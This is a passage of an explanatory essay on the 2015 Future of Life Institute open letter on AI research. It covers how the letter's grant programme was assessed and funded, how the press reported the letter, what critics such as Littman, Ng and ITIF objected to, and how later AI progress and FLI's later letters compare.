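- Nine more were promising enough that it might have funded them itself, and were unlikely to have happened without the competition.
- Six dealt with policy and strategy. It would probably not have funded these, and thought at least some of them would have gone ahead anyway.
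- Eight went to people or organisations in the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. It thought they were "somewhat likely" to have done similar work without the grants.
- Two paid for training programmes at or connected with the Center for Applied Rationality, which it later funded itself.

Open Philanthropy clearly credited the competition with new and promising work in about nine cases, or perhaps 13 if the first group also depended on it. These groups cover at most 29 of the 37 grants.

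It also looked at what its own contribution had achieved. About eight projects had been below the cut-off when it decided to add money. Judging by their first-year reports, six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Lempel thought the results justified the money but was less sure they justified the time he had spent.

Open Philanthropy had also become more worried that researchers were describing work they would have done anyway as AI safety research, though it did not say how many projects it had in mind. The small grants may have encouraged such relabeling. Many of the projects lasted three years on about $60,000 a year, which Open Philanthropy noted was less than the likely cost of one graduate student. Adapting an existing line of research on that budget is much easier than starting a new one.

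Open Philanthropy's assessment was not independent. It had helped pay for the grants and had a representative on the review panel. Daniel Dewey, whose judgements it relied on for the first two groups, had helped FLI run the competition and co-written the priorities document before joining Open Philanthropy. FLI staff also reviewed the text before publication. Open Philanthropy disclosed all this, and said that it had not examined the projects in depth and had low confidence in its ratings. It mostly avoided naming projects, so outsiders cannot check the ratings. Since everyone involved had reason to want the programme to look good, the criticisms are probably more reliable than the praise.

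### Effects on government funders

The best evidence of a wider effect concerns the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency that funds basic research. Open Philanthropy understood that Héctor Muñoz-Avila, a programme director there, contacted Russell partly because of the letter. Russell then argued for including language similar to FLI's in an NSF call for research on AI systems that monitor and assess themselves. Open Philanthropy did not know whether the grant competition had also played a part. This is a second-hand account of one call for proposals, but it describes a specific way the letter reached a much larger funder.

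The evidence about DARPA, the US military's research agency, is much weaker. Open Philanthropy thought DARPA's programme on "explainable artificial intelligence" might be related to the interest and press coverage around FLI's competition, but had no specific information about a connection. Researchers had wanted AI systems to explain themselves long before 2015, and DARPA had its own reasons to want this, so it could easily have started the programme without FLI.

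### The rest of the pledge

When FLI announced the first grants, it planned to spend the remaining $4 million of Musk's pledge on whichever areas proved most promising. It held its second competition in 2018, on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. According to FLI's *2018 Annual Report* (2019), 181 teams asked for $47 million and ten shared $2 million. The largest grants, $276,000 each, went to Allan Dafoe's programme on AI governance and Marcus Hutter's mathematical work on controlling AI. Both rounds were part of Musk's original pledge, according to Conn's *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (2018).

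The two rounds account for $8 million. Whether Musk paid the other $2 million is hard to establish, because the public records are incomplete:

- **Tax filings.** The filings that ProPublica has collected show that FLI received about $13.3 million in contributions from 2015 to 2020. That would be enough to include the whole pledge, but the figures cover all donors together.
- **The donor-advised fund.** FLI made its grants through an account at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, and some of the money may never have passed through FLI's own books. Its annual report puts spending in 2015 at $2.9 million, while its tax filing for the year shows $1.7 million.
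- **The Musk Foundation.** Coren (2020), in *All the causes Elon Musk's foundation has donated money to since 2002*, found that the foundation gave away an average of under $500,000 a year up to 2015 and had only $57,000 left that year. Musk probably paid the first instalment some other way.
- **A figure of $9 million.** An unsigned blog post, Socialism Or Your Money Back's *Spending their money on charity* (2019), reports that Tegmark received this much from Musk for research at FLI. The post gives no source for the number.

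*Elon Musk gave $5.7 billion to charity last year* (Alexander, 2022) reports that the Musk Foundation also sent FLI $4 million in 2021, but does not connect this with the pledge. With the $8 million in grants, that would bring Musk's total to $12 million, so he has probably given FLI more than the $10 million he promised in 2015, though perhaps not all of it for the grants programme.

### Later funding

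The 2015 round is small by recent standards. FLI alone spent about $17 million in 2024, and its *Finances* puts grants to other organisations at 49% of that, or roughly $8.3 million. One year of FLI's grants, which now cover more than AI research, exceeds everything it awarded in 2015 for projects lasting up to three years. Musk is no longer its main source of money. FLI recorded $670 million in contributions in 2021, the year it received a very large gift from Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum.

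Open Philanthropy later ran its own, larger competition. It recommended $15,700,072, more than twice the total of FLI's first round, for alignment projects that worked with deep learning, the subject it had found under-represented in 2015. One recipient was Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan, who had received $200,000 from FLI in 2015 to study the risks that AI traders pose to financial markets.

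## How was the letter reported, and what did its critics object to?

Most people who heard about the letter in January 2015 probably knew it only from headlines. In its four paragraphs, the signatories "recommend expanded research". They make no promises and do not ask anyone to slow down, though many reporters wrote as if they had made promises and called for a slowdown.

### The headlines

BBC News ran a mostly accurate article under a misleading headline, *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*. The signatories actually wanted more research of a particular kind. The article described the hoped-for benefits and the proposed research on unemployment, and quoted the letter's central demand. It ended with Hawking's warning from the month before that AI could end the human race, and a hurried reader might have thought the warning came from the letter.

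CNET's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (Statt, 2015) began with a "sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind" and described the letter as a pledge to coordinate progress so that AI would not escape human control. Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks* explained that the signatories were not calling for a ban, but its headline still called the letter a warning. eTeknix reported that the signatories were imploring the military to give AI a lower priority, although the letter does not mention the military. FLI does not seem to have minded much. In FLI's announcement, Galef listed 13 outlets as sample coverage, including the BBC and CNET, without correcting any of them.

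The journalist Erik Sofge objected within days in Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015). He called the letter "a pretty bloodless affair" and accused reporters of lying about it. He pointed out that neither the BBC nor CNET had quoted anyone who worked on the letter, and that reporters kept using old remarks by Musk and Hawking instead. Selman told Sofge that the letter was meant to calm the hysteria and draw attention to nearer problems, such as a mortgage company's software digging too far into an applicant's data. Selman said an AI takeover was "not that big of a worry for us", and he thought "a few people" should study it. Krakovna, one of FLI's founders, was alarmed that reporters had focused on superintelligence. She said FLI had wanted to show that AI researchers were responsible.

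Then Musk announced his $10 million and spoke of scenarios in which civilisation never recovers. Sofge conceded in an update that he had "underplayed FLI's interest in taking immediate action related to superintelligence", or perhaps underestimated how panicked Musk was.

Sofge was right about the headlines, but the first version of his article understated FLI's worry. Of the four scientists behind the newspaper warning of May 2014, Russell drafted the letter, Tegmark ran FLI and Hawking was one of its advisers. So reporters had good reason to connect the letter with superintelligence, though they were wrong to attribute that connection to the signatories. Selman and Krakovna spoke after the alarming headlines appeared, when they had a strong reason to stress the moderate side.

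By April 2017 Open Philanthropy had the impression that popular articles on AI risk had become somewhat more accurate and more sympathetic. It did not know how large the change was or whether FLI's grants had contributed, and it gave no count of articles.

### Littman and the limits of computation

Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, made the most technical objection. Littman (2015) accepted that AI would keep improving and that it carried risks, but argued that an intelligence explosion "demonstrably violates what we know of computer science". Part of his case is that chip factories keep getting more expensive and that physics limits how fast a transistor can switch. The rest comes from complexity theory, which studies how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size.

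For some problems, the work seems to grow exponentially. If every extra item doubles the running time, a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more items in the same time, because 2^20 is roughly a million. Selman made a similar point when he told Sofge that even unlimited resources would not mean an exponential increase in ability. If designing a smarter machine is a problem of this kind, a self-improving system would soon spend enormous resources on tiny gains.

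Littman's main example contains a mistake. He says that factoring large numbers, which would break much of the encryption used online, is "NP-complete". A problem is in NP if a fast program can check a proposed solution, and a problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for all the others. Nobody has shown that factoring is NP-complete, and most specialists doubt it. A large quantum computer could in theory factor quickly, but nobody knows a comparable method for NP-complete problems. Still, factoring seems hard for ordinary computers, so Littman could have made his point with a better example.

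The bigger problem is that these results are about exact solutions in the worst case. The definition in the Future of Life Institute's *Machine Reasoning and the Rise of Artificial General Intelligences* (2018) counts the steps an algorithm needs "in the worst case for an instance of a given size". Finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities is a standard hard problem, and 20 cities allow about 61 quadrillion trips. Yet researchers have solved it exactly for up to 85,900 cities, as the writer Gwern Branwen points out in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. By 2007 they had also found a round trip through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible.

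Littman comes close to making this reply himself. He asks how people solve such hard problems and answers that "we cheat", by building simplified mental models. Machines can use simplifications too. In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), Russell explained that chess programs look about a dozen moves ahead and then estimate how good the position is. He estimated that travelling to a conference takes a person 1.3 billion physical actions. Nobody could plan these one by one, so people plan in larger steps, such as booking a flight. To outdo people, a machine needs only better shortcuts than theirs. *Scaling-up AI Systems* (Selman, Gomes and Williams, 2017) placed chess and Go in classes thought to be even harder than the NP-complete problems, and by then programs had beaten the best human players at both.

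FLI paid for some of this work. *AI Researcher Bart Selman* (Kumar, 2016) lists a recommended award of $24,950 from the 2015 competition for Selman to study whether complexity would slow AI down once it passed human level.

A stronger version of the objection relies on diminishing returns instead of worst cases. The writer Ramez Naam, whom *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes at length, supposed that the work needed to design a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. Say a human team has intelligence 1 and does one unit of work, enough to design a system of intelligence 1. If N copies of a system with intelligence I work together, and the work divides perfectly among them, they can design a system of intelligence

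I_new = √(N × I)

One system of intelligence 2 can then design a successor of intelligence 1.41, only about 70% of its own level, and the process dies out. But a hundred copies can design one of intelligence 14. The result depends on whether the number of copies can keep growing, how well they share the work, and whether the square is the right exponent, none of which was known in 2015.

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that believers in an intelligence explosion also rely on assumptions about growth that they have not adequately supported. Littman could therefore reasonably doubt that an explosion would happen, but he had not shown that it was impossible.

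Limits on what can be computed may also make AI safety harder to guarantee. Russell told Quanta Magazine that Alan Turing had proved no program can decide for every other program whether it will ever stop. If an AI system could rewrite itself as any program, nobody could prove that every possible successor would behave well. Russell did not know whether real systems could change themselves so freely, since each new version would build on the last one and its experience.

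### Would computers become great mathematicians?

Selman also told Popular Science that it was "much less clear" whether computers would become great programmers or great mathematicians. He thought there were real computational barriers, possibly fundamental ones.

The barriers he had in mind have not held, at least in mathematics. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the problem. The problem concerns bounded linear operators, which are well-behaved rules for transforming vectors, on a standard kind of infinite-dimensional space. The question is whether every such operator keeps the vectors of some smaller closed space within that space, excluding the space that contains only zero. The paper constructs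 an operator for which no such space exists. An internal Anthropic model found the argument, the company's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

Programming has changed as well. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes how Claude, supervised by one engineer, moved about 535,000 lines of code to Rust in 11 days.

These results are strong evidence against a fundamental barrier below the level of expert mathematicians and programmers, but they do not show that an intelligence explosion is under way. That would require AI systems to speed up AI research so much that each generation produced the next one faster. Proofs are unusually convenient for machines to work on because a checker can confirm them with little computation, whereas AI research often needs expensive experiments. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November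 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The figure for writing code that serves models was only 25%. This is fast progress towards automating research, but a count of finished tasks does not measure how much faster AI is improving.

### Ng and the nearer harms

Andrew Ng, who worked on AI at the Chinese search company Baidu, thought people were worrying about the wrong thing. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, an early 2015 interview, he compared trying to stop AI from turning evil with fighting overpopulation on Mars. He said it might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, but he did not see how to work on it productively now. He was more concerned that machines would displace workers faster than industrialisation had. By 2017 he was saying that hype about evil AI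 whitewashed job losses, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017).

Ng's criticism mostly doesn't apply to the letter, because he was responding to people like Musk and Hawking, and the priorities document has a section on jobs, wages and inequality. It applies better to the grants, since FLI intended most of Musk's money for technical research.

Ng also said he saw no path for today's software "to turn evil", but Russell's argument does not depend on AI being evil or conscious. Russell gave Quanta Magazine the example of a domestic robot that finds the fridge empty and the children hungry. Without any bad intentions, it cooks the cat because it has an incomplete picture of what the family values.

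The comparison with Mars depends on how far away powerful AI was. Ng suggested hundreds or thousands of years, then added that he didn't know. In a 2014 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, AI researchers on average gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040 and 90% by 2075. People who took the idea seriously may have been more likely to answer, so those dates could be too early. But even a modest chance within a few decades would make Mars a poor comparison, particularly if the hardest questions could take decades to answer, as Russell and Tegmark argued in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* (2015). Ng's doubt that anyone could do useful work so early is harder to dismiss, because the priorities document never showed that early research would be useful.

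### Famous people and experts

Sofge returned to the subject when Bill Gates said he was worried too. In Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015), he asked why anyone should listen to Gates, Musk and Hawking when "genuine" AI researchers were not worried about superintelligence sneaking up on them. He had put the question to Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio, and Dileep George and Scott Phoenix of the start-up Vicarious. In a shorter article for the magazine's March issue, *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, Bengio said his colleagues worried more about fear-mongering, which could put off students and investors. He also feared that someone who believed the claims might attack researchers.

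All four are on FLI's list of prominent signatories. Their answers are good evidence that many AI researchers were calm about superintelligence, but they hardly count against a letter they had all endorsed.

Musk and Hawking did not start the letter. Russell was the first to sign it and Musk the 37th, according to Quanta Magazine. Other established researchers had also expressed serious concern. Richard Sutton told the Puerto Rico conference that there was a significant chance of human-level AI within the audience's lifetimes and that such systems would not be under human control. David McAllester, who had taught at MIT, had called the prospect of machines designing better versions of themselves "incredibly dangerous". Neither these examples nor Sofge's four interviews show how common such concern was among experts.

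The two camps were also closer than they appeared in the headlines. LeCun thought an AI uprising was very unlikely and very distant, but he still wanted people to think about it and design precautions. The camps disagreed mainly about how soon to start and how much effort to devote to it.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, repeated the complaint about celebrities at the end of the year. It gives an annual Luddite Award for what it considers the worst anti-technology ideas. ITIF (2015) nominated "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse, naming Musk and Hawking, and listed campaigners against "killer robots" separately. ITIF (2016) announced that the alarmists had won with 27% of a public vote on ten candidates. ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, feared that alarm would discourage investment in AI.

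It is not certain that the award was about this letter, because ITIF's announcements name people but no texts. Gizmodo connected the winning nomination with the January letter, while The Independent's *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* connected it with a July letter on autonomous weapons. Russell and Tegmark took the award as an attack on both letters. They replied that they wanted AI research to continue, and that investment had risen to record levels while people debated AI's dangers. Investment has grown enormously since then, so Atkinson's fear looks misplaced.

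### What a signature meant

Signing did not commit anyone to a view about superintelligence, a change in their research, or spending money. LeCun and Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, both signed and remained sceptics. Bengio also signed, and a year later he still doubted that AI could rapidly improve itself. In an interview excerpted in V_V's *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks* (2016), he said he worried more about military misuse, manipulative advertising and unemployment, though he thought people ought to discuss the long-term risks.

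Some of the signatories became much more worried later. David Krueger, then a doctoral student in Bengio's laboratory, commented under V_V's post that Bengio, LeCun and Ng had all "moved on this issue". Krueger later proposed a one-sentence public statement, which the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023. Its signatories agreed that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* noted that Hinton and Bengio headed the list of signatories and that LeCun was absent. Selman signed too, eight years after telling Sofge that an AI takeover was not a big worry.

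FLI's own requests also became far more demanding:

| Date | What FLI's letter asked for | Signatures |
|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | More research on robust and beneficial AI | 11,251 |
| July 2015 | A ban on offensive autonomous weapons | Over 1,000 early on |
| March 2023 | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Over 30,000 |
| 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support | 134,015 |

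Signing the January letter did not mean endorsing the separate letter on autonomous weapons. IBTimes UK distinguished the two but still described the January letter as a pledge that AI would not grow beyond human control.

FLI's Anthony Aguirre, who helped draft the 2023 letter, explained the change of tone to Joshua Brustein of Bloomberg Businessweek. "What there wasn't then was giant companies competing with one another," he said of 2015. In *AI is moving fast enough to break things. Sound familiar?*, Brustein observed that the concerns FLI published in 2015 included neither corporate competition nor mass-produced misinformation. Companies could easily support a request for research because it required nothing of them. None of the major AI companies agreed to the pause the 2023 letter called for, CBS News reported, and Musk, that letter's best-known signatory, was quietly founding his own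 AI company at the time.
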